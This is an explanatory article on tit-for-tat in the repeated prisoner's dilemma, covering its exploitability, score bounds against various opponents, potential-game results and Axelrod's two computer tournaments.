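# Tit-for-tat and how far cooperative strategies can be exploited

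## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its main strategies

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each side gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does so than if both do. Tit-for-tat is a strategy for playing this game repeatedly against the same opponent. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the opponent did in the round before. Social scientists have used the repeated game to model arms races and price competition between firms, and biologists have used it to explain why unrelated animals help one another. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the second of these. The strategy has a reputation for cooperating without inviting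 exploitation, but whether it deserves this depends on the opponent, the length of the game and what one counts as exploitation.

### A single round

In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod (1984) scored the outcomes with the points below in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call these the conventional values in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*

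| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 for each | S = 0 for the player, T = 5 for the opponent |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 for the player, S = 0 for the opponent | P = 1 for each |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S). Other numbers would work as long as T > R > P > S. Theorists add a second condition for the repeated game, 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 exceeds 5. This condition stops the players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Each would average 2.5 points a round that way, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

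If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it earns more whatever the opponent does, so a player who cares only about points doesn't need to guess the other's move. The opponent can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

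The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives an everyday example of the dilemma. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's color, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, yet both would be happier after a swap than if both kept their caps.

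### Flood and Dresher's experiment, and what repetition changes

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in January 1950 they had two people play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the name, along with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that the stakes were in pennies and differed between the two players. If both had defected every time, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents, while if both had cooperated every time, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents.

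Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the hypothesis that people play Nash equilibria, and Flood suggested a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory in *Some Experimental Games* (1958). John Nash disagreed. He told them that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one large game with many moves, and that a strategy for that game has to include reactions to what the other player has done. He described a pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. He wrote that these two strategies are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed end.

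The proviso about the end matters because, if both players know that the hundredth round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both may as well defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom take the reasoning that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Early experimenters also disagreed about whether repetition brings much cooperation. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) contrasted results showing little cooperation with his own higher figures, and attributed the conflict mainly to differences in experimental technique.

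Theorists remove the known last round by letting the game continue after each round with a fixed probability w, called the continuation probability. The expected length is then 1/(1 − w) rounds, or ten rounds when w = 0.9. Axelrod treats w more broadly, as the weight of the next round's payoff relative to the present one, but the totals are calculated the same way. A player who gets 3 points in every round can expect a total of 3/(1 − w) points, or 30 when w = 0.9.

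Now take an opponent who uses Nash's strategy. A player who never defects expects those 30 points. One who defects from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 9 = 14. More generally, cooperation does at least as well as defection when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which rearranges to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for the chance of another round is one half. Below that, the expected loss from the opponent's retaliation is smaller than the two points a player gains by a first defection, so defecting is the better choice, as it is in a single round.

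### Five basic strategies

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that specifies what to do, possibly at random, after every possible history of play. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore what the other player does. Random play cooperates or defects with equal probability each round. Grim trigger is the current name for Nash's strategy, which Axelrod calls permanent retaliation. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat retaliates against a defection for only one round, unless the opponent defects again.

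In the match below, each strategy plays an opponent who makes the same fixed sequence of six moves (C for cooperate, D for defect). The figures for random play are averages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Own points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Opponent's moves* | C | C | D | D | C | C | | |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | 12 | 22 |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 22 | 2 |
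| Random play | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 17 | 12 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 17 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | C | 15 | 15 |

Tit-for-tat loses round 3 by 0 to 5 because it can respond to a defection only in the next round. It wins round 5 by 5 to 0 because of the same delay, as it is still copying the opponent's defection from round 4 when the opponent has gone back to cooperating. By round 6 both are cooperating again, whereas grim trigger keeps defecting. In Axelrod's terms, both strategies are nice, because they never defect first, and retaliatory, because they answer a defection promptly, but only tit-for-tat is also forgiving.

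Always-defect has the highest score in the table, but this is weak evidence for the strategy because the opponent's moves do not depend on the other side's. The opponent's scores, in the last column, are more informative. An opponent who cooperated in all six rounds would have earned 18 points against tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always-cooperate. Two defections cut that to 15 against tit-for-tat and 12 against grim trigger, but raised it to 22 against always-cooperate.

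Anatol Rapoport, who entered tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, had already studied it with Albert Chammah in their book on the prisoner's dilemma, as Amnon Rapoport (not to be confused with Anatol) and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp and Amnon Rapoport had also studied it before the tournaments. Kopelman's tribute to Anatol describes him as a scholar who applied mathematical models to biology and the social sciences and also wrote on semantics and ethics. Axelrod thought tit-for-tat was probably the most widely known rule for playing the game. Experimenters had found that human players cooperated a good deal with it.

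### Writing a strategy as four numbers

Many strategies are memory-one, meaning that each move depends only on the outcome of the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, fully describe such a strategy. The usual order of the probabilities is after both players cooperated, after only the opponent defected, after only the player defected, and after both defected.

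Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) with an opening cooperation. The ones apply after the opponent cooperated and the zeros after the opponent defected, regardless of the player's own last move. Always-cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0) and random play is (½, ½, ½, ½). Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, can also be written this way. It is (1, 0, 0, 0) with an opening cooperation, because after one defection the two players never again cooperate in the same round. Changing both zeros in tit-for-tat to a small probability g gives generous tit-for-tat, one of several more forgiving variants. A rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row needs a longer memory and cannot be written as four numbers.

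### Best replies

The best reply to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most against that opponent. Axelrod's first formal proposition is that, when w is high enough, no strategy is the best reply to every opponent. He proves it with two opponents. The best reply to always-defect is to defect in every round, while the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect. No opening move suits both, and a player cannot know before the first round which opponent it faces. Axelrod observes that chess players can safely plan for the move they fear most, because their interests are wholly opposed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans for the worst will defect and so lose the cooperation that many opponents would have returned.

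A modest change in an opponent's behavior can change the best reply. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents play three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their latest move only with a certain probability, to see whether they would respond to small variations in that probability. Suppose such an opponent copies with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. With the payoffs used here, steady cooperation averages 3p points a round in a long game, steady defection 5 − 4p, and alternating between the two 2 + p/2. Steady cooperation is therefore best when p is above 0.8, steady defection when p is below two thirds, and alternating when p is between those values.

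A strategy is therefore optimal only against a particular opponent or a known mixture of opponents. Tit-for-tat is not the best reply to always-cooperate, against which it earns 3 points a round when defecting would earn 5, nor to always-defect or random play. If w is high enough, it is a best reply to itself, though always-cooperate does equally well against it. The usual claim is that tit-for-tat is robust, meaning that it does well against many kinds of opponent without necessarily being the best reply to any of them. This claim can fail when the range of opponents changes.

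### Outscored, exploitable, or below the security level

A player can be said to lose to an opponent in three senses, and tit-for-tat fares differently in each.

Tit-for-tat can never earn more points than its opponent in a match, as Rapoport and colleagues stress. It gains on an opponent only by defecting while the opponent cooperates, and it defects only to copy a defection the opponent has already made, so it finishes either level or 5 points behind. This matters if the aim is to win matches, but a player who wants to collect points does far better with 297 against an opponent's 302 than with 104 against 99.

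A strategy is exploitable when an opponent earns more against it by defecting, at least sometimes, than by always cooperating. The strategy's own score does not affect whether it is exploitable. Always-cooperate is exploitable in any game. Tit-for-tat is not, provided that w is high enough and both sides carry out and observe moves without error. Under this definition, always-defect is exploitable too, because an opponent gets 1 by defecting against it and 0 by cooperating, and so has no reason to cooperate.

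The security level is the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Cooperating guarantees only 0 in a round and defecting guarantees 1, so the security level is P, or 1 point a round, and always-defect secures it. A player who falls below it would have done better to defect throughout.

Three matches of 100 rounds show how the senses differ. The security level for each match is 100 points, and an opponent who always cooperated would earn 300 against either strategy.

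| Strategy and opponent | Points | Outscored? | Did defecting pay the opponent? | Below security level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate against always-defect | 0 to 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 100 |
| Tit-for-tat against always-defect | 99 to 104 | Yes | No | Yes, by 1 |
| Tit-for-tat against an opponent who defects only in round 100 | 297 to 302 | Yes | Yes, by 2 | No |

The last line depends on the opponent knowing which round is the last, which an uncertain ending prevents. A player who falls below the security level is always outscored, because the two players together earn at least 2 points in every round, so if one averages less than 1, the other must average more. A player can, however, be outscored without falling below the security level. Tit-for-tat can never fall below that level by more than the single point shown in the second line, however long the match and whoever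 the opponent. Before tit-for-tat can receive the sucker's payoff a second time, the opponent must cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and tit-for-tat earns 5 points in that round.

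## What tit-for-tat earns against each kind of opponent

How much a player gives up by using tit-for-tat depends heavily on the opponent. Axelrod's first tournament used 200-round matches, and he suggested two benchmarks for their scores. Two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each, and two who always defect earn 200 each. Possible scores range from 0 to 1,000.

### Scores over 200 rounds

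The table shows what three strategies earn against each of four opponents, and the most that any strategy could earn against that opponent. The last column shows how far tit-for-tat falls short of this maximum. Scores against random play are averages, rounded to the nearest point.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Best reply | Tit-for-tat's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
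| Always-cooperate | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Always-defect | 199 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Random play | 449 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 151 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 600 | 204 | 602 | 2 |
| **Total** | 1,848 | 1,500 | 2,004 | 2,402 | 554 |

Against always-defect, tit-for-tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 199, for a total of 199 to its opponent's 204. Against random play, it averages 1.5 points in the first round, because it cooperates and the opponent does so only half the time. In every later round, tit-for-tat repeats the opponent's last random move while the opponent makes a new one, so all four outcomes are equally likely and tit-for-tat averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Over all 200 rounds, tit-for-tat averages 449.25 points and the random player 451.75.

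Always-cooperate does no better than tit-for-tat in any row of the table. The two earn the same against opponents who never defect first. Against always-defect, always-cooperate gets 0 points while its opponent gets 1,000, and against random play it earns about 149 points less than tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat scores almost as well as the best possible reply to always-defect and to itself. It loses 1 point to always-defect by cooperating in the first round, before its opponent has defected. When it plays itself, it scores 2 points less than it would by defecting in the final round, but doing that requires knowing which round is the last.

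The shortfall against random play is larger. A player can't influence a random opponent, so each cooperative move earns 1.5 points less on average than defecting would, and tit-for-tat cooperates about a hundred times a match. Contestants in Axelrod's first tournament knew they would face a random program, and he thought tit-for-tat was too generous with it. Tit-for-tat averaged 441 points a match against that program, while the grim trigger entry averaged 598. A random opponent usually defects within the first few rounds, and grim trigger then defects every time, which is the best reply to random play.

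Tit-for-tat's largest shortfall by far is against always-cooperate, where it earns 400 points less than it could. It never defects first, so it never detects that this opponent would tolerate defection. A player could test for this by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If the opponent doesn't retaliate, the player defects from then on, and otherwise the player goes back to cooperating. This earns 998 points against always-cooperate and 599 against tit-for-tat, which is 398 more and 1 less than tit-for-tat would earn against them. Against grim trigger, however, the same test earns only about 200 points instead of 600, even if the player soon sees that the opponent has stopped cooperating and defects too. Whether testing raises a player's total score therefore depends largely on how many unconditional cooperators there are for each grim trigger.

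Axelrod thought, based on his tournaments, that testing an opponent usually loses more points than it gains. The tests provoked retaliation, and the two programs then had trouble getting out of a cycle of defection. Programs that tried to identify hopeless opponents also gave up on some that a more patient player could have brought back to cooperation. These results depend on which programs people submitted, and testing could do better against a different set of opponents.

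The totals in the table depend heavily on the set of opponents. A player who met these four opponents once each would do best with always-defect, because two of the four never retaliate. Adding grim trigger as a fifth opponent gives tit-for-tat another 600 points and always-defect another 204, which puts tit-for-tat ahead by 2,448 to 2,208. Grim trigger would earn about 2,596 against the same five, since it loses much less to random play. Calling tit-for-tat robust therefore assumes that enough of its opponents retaliate and that few are as unresponsive as a random player.

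### Why no strategy can close every gap

No strategy could earn the best-reply score in every row of the table. A player would have to defect first to get 1,000 points against always-cooperate and cooperate first to get 602 against tit-for-tat, but can't tell these two opponents apart before the first move. Axelrod's proposition that no strategy is best against every opponent when w is high enough is based on the same difficulty. Choosing the first move at random doesn't help, because the player then risks losing points against either opponent.

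Axelrod's proof uses two opponents, always-defect and grim trigger, and the wrong opening move loses far more against grim trigger. In a 200-round match, opening with cooperation loses 1 point against always-defect. Opening with defection loses 398 against grim trigger, because it reduces the most the player can earn from 602 points to 204. If every opponent were one of these two types, cooperating first would earn more on average as long as more than one in 399 was a grim trigger. This is a good argument for tit-for-tat's opening move, but only against opponents that punish a first defection. Always-cooperate does not, and cooperating first against it gives up 2 points.

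### How far tit-for-tat can fall behind

Tit-for-tat always finishes a match either level with its opponent or T − S points behind (5 points here). The two players earn the same in any round where they make the same move, so only rounds where their moves differ can change the gap between their totals.

The first round in which the players make different moves must be one in which tit-for-tat cooperates and the opponent defects, because tit-for-tat never defects first. This puts tit-for-tat 5 points behind. It then defects in every round up to and including the one in which the opponent next cooperates. The gap stays the same while both defect, and tit-for-tat regains the 5 points when the opponent cooperates. Rounds in which tit-for-tat alone cooperates therefore alternate with rounds in which it alone defects, so there can be at most one more of the first kind than of the second.

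The final gap therefore depends only on the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat ends 5 points behind if that move was a defection and level otherwise. The random player defects in the last round half the time, so it finishes 2.5 points ahead on average. An uncertain ending changes little, since the expected gap is still 5 points times the chance that the opponent defects in the last round.

In an endless match, a gap of 5 points averages out to zero per round. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, shows that tit-for-tat makes the two players' long-run average payoffs equal whatever the opponent does. As Ueda remarks, this also means that tit-for-tat can never win. It is a zero-determinant strategy, which means that it imposes a fixed linear relation on the two players' payoffs.

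The bound limits the gap between the players' scores but not how much either of them earns. It is therefore of little practical use when a mistaken move sets off a long exchange of defections, because both players can stay nearly level while earning much less than 3 points a round.

The same alternation explains why tit-for-tat can fall only 1 point below the security total in this game, though the argument also requires T + S to be at least 2P, as it is here (5 against 2). We can pair each round in which tit-for-tat alone cooperates with the later round in which it alone defects. Each pair gives tit-for-tat T + S points, which is at least the security level of 2P for two rounds. Rounds in which both players make the same move give it R or P, which is also at least the security level. At most one round is left unpaired, and in that round tit-for-tat gets S instead of P, so its total is never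 more than P − S below the security total.

Some prisoner's dilemmas do not meet the condition. Suppose the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −1. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating holds tit-for-tat to 3 points every two rounds, while always-defect guarantees 4. Over 200 rounds tit-for-tat earns 300 points, 100 fewer than the guaranteed total. The opponent also earns only 300 and could have earned 600 by cooperating, so the danger comes only from someone willing to give up points to do harm.

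### When cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat

When neither player knows which round is the last, whether to cooperate with tit-for-tat depends on w. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move, so its opponent is always in one of two situations: tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or about to defect. The opponent can do no better than to pick one move for each situation and stick to it. If the opponent cooperates whenever tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, tit-for-tat will keep cooperating. If the opponent defects instead, tit-for-tat defects next, and the opponent can either keep defecting or cooperate once to restore tit-for-tat's cooperation before defecting again.

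This leaves three candidates for the best reply, with these expected totals:

- always cooperate: R/(1 − w)
- always defect: T + wP/(1 − w)
- alternate, starting with a defection: (T + wS)/(1 − w²)

Cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same condition as for grim trigger, because both strategies answer constant defection in the same way. The comparison with alternating is a matter of two rounds at a time. A defection gains T − R, or 2 points, at once. Making up for it costs R − S, or 3 points, in the next round, and the player will reach that round only with probability w. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as alternating when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Putting the two together, cooperating is a best reply when

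w ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3, which gives an expected match length of at least three rounds. Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, used such conditions to show when no player can score above the average in a population of tit-for-tat players.

The expected totals for four values of w show how the best reply changes. The highest total in each row is in bold.

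| w | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | **5.25** |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | **5.95** | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | **7.81** | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | **30.00** | 26.32 | 14.00 |

Axelrod notes that when w is below one half, even constant defection scores higher against tit-for-tat than cooperation does. Alternating between defection and cooperation scores higher still until w falls to one quarter, below which constant defection is the best reply.

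Tit-for-tat is thus exploitable in some games where grim trigger is not. When w lies between 1/2 and 2/3, an opponent of grim trigger should always cooperate, while an opponent of tit-for-tat should alternate between defecting and cooperating. This is because tit-for-tat forgives an opponent who accepts the sucker's payoff for one round, while grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

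If w meets the condition, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, as neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Ueda points out that this equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because it deters defection with a threat that a player would sometimes do better not to carry out. Suppose w is 0.9 and one of the two has defected once. If the other retaliates, they will take turns defecting from then on, and the one who retaliates can expect 26.3 points. Letting the defection pass would restore mutual cooperation, which is worth 30 points.

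### Where the bound fails

The proof that tit-for-tat falls at most T − S points behind requires only that each player has two moves and that the game treats both players alike, not that defecting is tempting. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two players each swerve or go straight. Both get 3 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. An opponent who goes straight while the tit-for-tat player swerves moves 3 points ahead. To do so again, the opponent must first swerve while the tit-for-tat player goes straight, which erases that lead.

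Duersch and colleagues call tit-for-tat essentially unbeatable in a game if no opponent can ever build a total lead greater than the largest lead possible in one round. The opponent may be endlessly patient and know exactly what the tit-for-tat player will do. Tit-for-tat may open with any move, because many games have no obviously cooperative move. They prove that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game.

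In an exact potential game, there is a single function of the two moves that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes move. The prisoner's dilemma has such a function, with the value 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. The first defection raises it by 2 and the second by 1 because a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector.

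For symmetric games, this amounts to saying that one can give each move x a number f(x) so that a player's lead in any round is the number of their own move minus the number of the opponent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection has the number 5 and cooperation 0. The proof that tit-for-tat is unbeatable in such games is then short. Suppose tit-for-tat opens with y and the opponent plays x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Because tit-for-tat copies each move one round later, the opponent's total lead is

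[f(x₁) − f(y)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y).

Everything cancels except the lead that the opponent's last move would have over tit-for-tat's first move in a single round.

Many games that economists study have this property. Duersch and colleagues list competition between two firms that face linear demand and choose how much to produce, contributions to a public good, and the use of a shared resource such as a fishery. Every symmetric game with two moves also has it.

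Rock-paper-scissors has no such set of numbers. Each move would need a higher number than the one it beats, which is impossible because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. An opponent who repeatedly plays paper, scissors and rock in that order always beats their own previous move, which is the move tit-for-tat copies. The opponent therefore wins every round after the first, and their lead grows without limit. The proof that only potential games are safe generalizes this example. If the leads between three moves don't cancel around a cycle, repeating the cycle in one direction or the other increases the opponent's lead each time.

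A small change to the payoffs can remove tit-for-tat's protection against exploitation. Ueda describes a three-move game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Move 2 beats move 1 by 2 points, and move 3 beats move 1 by 1 point but loses to move 2 by 1 point. An opponent who cycles through moves 1, 3 and 2 wins a point from tit-for-tat in two rounds out of three and loses 2 points in the other, so both players average zero. Ueda then changes only the result of move 1 against move 2, making it a draw. The same cycle now gives the opponent two wins and a draw, and tit-for-tat loses an average of two thirds of a point per round for as long as the game lasts.

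Tit-for-tat can be exploited partly because it copies the opponent's last move whether or not that move scored well. Duersch and colleagues compare it with a rule they call imitate-if-better, which copies the opponent's last move only if the opponent earned more in that round. In one of their examples, a game with three moves, A, B and C, an opponent who cycles through the moves gains 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds. Because C outscores both other moves, an imitate-if-better player who reaches C stays there, and the opponent's lead stops growing.

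In the prisoner's dilemma, imitate-if-better is the same as grim trigger if it opens with cooperation and the same as always-defect if it opens with defection. Both are also essentially unbeatable, so this property is not a reason to prefer tit-for-tat to them. Always-defect is never behind in a match, yet it earns only 204 points against tit-for-tat over 200 rounds, where another tit-for-tat player would earn 600. More forgiving rules can lack this property. A rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row never retaliates against an opponent who defects every other round, and it loses to that opponent by 300 points to 800.

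## Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod turned to tournaments because earlier research was little help in learning how to play the repeated game well. In his view, most experiments had studied people who were new to the game, and theorists tended to change its rules until the dilemma disappeared. He therefore invited people who had published on game theory to write programs to play for them. He ranked the programs by their total points across all matches, so a strategy could come first without ever finishing a match ahead.

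### The first tournament

Axelrod (1980) reported the results of the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists sent in 14 programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which chose its moves at random. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

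Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the shortest program at four lines of code, won with an average of 504 points a match. The runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500 and was ten times as long. Most of the contestants already knew that tit-for-tat was strong, because Axelrod had sent them an account of a preliminary tournament in which it came second. Many of them started from tit-for-tat and tried to improve on it.

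The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod relaxed his definition of "nice" here to allow defection in the last two rounds. Two of the eight qualified only under this looser definition: the runner-up and an entry by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, who later co-wrote the 2015 re-examination of the tournament. Both beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score when one side defects in each of the last two rounds.

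Nice programs did well largely because there were so many of them. Each earned close to 600 points in every match against another nice program or its own copy, and their totals over those eight matches ranged only from 4,789 to 4,794. Their ranking therefore depended on their matches against the other seven programs. The table has separate columns for two of these, DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, which Axelrod named after their authors.

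| Nice entry | Average per match | Against DOWNING | Against GRAASKAMP | Against the other five, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 601 | 310 | 1,803 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 158 | 433 | 1,907 |
| Grofman | 482 | 309 | 376 | 1,754 |
| Shubik | 481 | 271 | 348 | 1,802 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 200 | 319 | 1,853 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | 207 | 307 | 1,798 |
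| Davis | 472 | 194 | 307 | 1,786 |

### How DOWNING and GRAASKAMP decided the order

Axelrod used the term kingmaker for a program that did poorly itself but largely determined the ranking at the top. One kingmaker was DOWNING, which finished tenth with an average of 391. Leslie Downing, who wrote it, had developed the underlying idea to explain how people play the game in laboratory experiments. As the match goes on, the program estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after DOWNING cooperates and after it defects. It then makes whichever choice would earn the most in the long run if those estimates were right. If the opponent seems equally likely to cooperate in both cases, DOWNING defects.

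DOWNING's trouble came from its starting values. It initially sets the probability that the opponent will cooperate at one half, whether DOWNING itself has just cooperated or defected, which treats the opponent as unresponsive. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 points a round and defecting 3, so DOWNING defects. The opponent's reply to that first move isn't known until the second round is over, so DOWNING defects again.

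DOWNING's next move depended on how the opponent had reacted. Tit-for-tat defects in round 2, so DOWNING's estimate of the chance of cooperation after a defection falls to zero. Defecting now looks worth 1 point a round, while cooperating still looks worth 1.5, so DOWNING switches to cooperation in round 3. Tit-for-tat defects in that round in response to DOWNING's second defection, and the two then cooperate for the remaining 197 rounds. Each earns 597 points, which matches the score Axelrod recorded.

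Grim trigger gives the same first reply but never returns to cooperation. DOWNING cooperates in rounds 3 and 4, gets only defection in return, and defects from then on. Grim trigger ends with 207 points to DOWNING's 202. Nydegger's program had the opposite weakness and must often have cooperated while DOWNING defected, because its 158 points are fewer than constant defection guarantees.

GRAASKAMP, which finished ninth, plays tit-for-tat for 50 rounds, defects once without provocation and then checks whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. If so, it goes back to cooperating. Otherwise, it defects once every 5 to 15 rounds. Tit-for-tat lost only 3 points in the exchange that followed the trial defection and finished with 597. No other nice entry scored more than 433 against GRAASKAMP.

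Tit-for-tat would not have won without both kingmakers, GRAASKAMP and DOWNING. It finished about 61 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi over 15 matches, but it had scored 287 more than they did against GRAASKAMP alone. Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won without GRAASKAMP in the tournament, and Nydegger would have won without DOWNING. Against the other five programs that were not nice, tit-for-tat earned less than any other nice entry. Rapoport and colleagues applied other scoring rules to the same matches and found that the ranking also depends on the rule used.

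### Two programs that added defections to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat did badly against five programs, including two small variations on itself, JOSS and FELD. JOSS, by the Swiss mathematician Johann Joss, always defects after its opponent defects. After its opponent cooperates, it defects 10 percent of the time and otherwise cooperates. Each of these defections would earn 2 extra points if it went unpunished.

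Axelrod printed one match between JOSS and tit-for-tat move by move. Both cooperated for five rounds, and JOSS defected in round 6. In round 7, tit-for-tat copied that defection while JOSS copied tit-for-tat's cooperation. They swapped moves in round 8 and kept alternating, with one of them defecting each round. In round 25, when tit-for-tat was due to defect, JOSS made another unprovoked defection. After that, both defected in every round because each was copying the other's last move.

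| Rounds | What happened | Tit-for-tat | JOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperated | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | They took turns defecting | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defected | 176 | 176 |
| **Total** | | **236** | **241** |

JOSS won the match by 5 points but scored about 360 fewer than it would have with steady mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat lost slightly more, although it had not defected first. The other four matches had similar results, and the average score over all five was 225 to 230. Axelrod thought that many contestants had considered whether an opponent would punish a defection, but not how their own program would respond to the punishment. A program that retaliates against retaliation ends up punishing itself for its own initial defection a round or two later.

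FELD, by the sociologist Scott Feld, also always defects after its opponent defects. After its opponent cooperates, it cooperates almost every time at first, but its rate of cooperation falls gradually to half by round 200. Tit-for-tat lost to it 280 to 285.

DOWNING lost to FELD by a far wider margin, 436 to 704. DOWNING's estimates cover the whole match, so FELD's early cooperation kept its estimate of how often FELD would return cooperation high long after FELD's behavior had changed. That estimate fell slowly, from nearly 1 to about three quarters. At three quarters, steady cooperation is still worth 2.25 points a round, compared with 2 for alternating between cooperation and defection and 1 for steady defection. DOWNING therefore never calculated that it should stop cooperating. The final scores fit a match in which it cooperated in every round after its two opening defections, while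 FELD exploited it about 54 times.

By the earlier definitions, DOWNING was both exploitable and heavily outscored. Yet it scored 436 points against FELD, the most of any program and 156 more than tit-for-tat. The same was true against JOSS, where DOWNING lost 540 to 634 but earned more than twice as much as tit-for-tat. Retaliation helps when it changes what the opponent does later. JOSS and FELD followed the same rules regardless, so punishing them only produced more defections by both sides.

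### Three programs that would have won

Axelrod found at least three programs that would have beaten tit-for-tat if anyone had entered them. Their averages against the 15 programs in the tournament were well above tit-for-tat's 504.

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only when the opponent has defected in both of the previous two rounds, would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had mailed the program to the contestants as a sample entry, so any of them could have submitted it. It loses 3 points to an isolated defection but does not retaliate, so it avoids the long exchange of defections that lowered tit-for-tat's scores against JOSS.

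LOOK AHEAD, which borrowed techniques from chess programs, would have averaged 520 points. It had won the preliminary tournament, and most contestants had the report of that tournament.

A version of DOWNING that starts by assuming its opponent will respond to its moves had the highest average, 542. That one change would have moved the program from tenth place to first.

All three would have gained from defecting less often than the programs people entered. Axelrod concluded that the contestants had been too quick to defect, had been too slow to forgive, and had underestimated how readily others would respond to cooperation. He found this striking because they were experts on the game. He also recognized that one tournament with 15 programs could not settle the matter, so he announced another.

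### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Axelrod recruited most of the new contestants through journals for users of small computers, and they ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. They all received a detailed analysis of the first tournament, including three programs that would have won it, and knew that their rivals had read it too.

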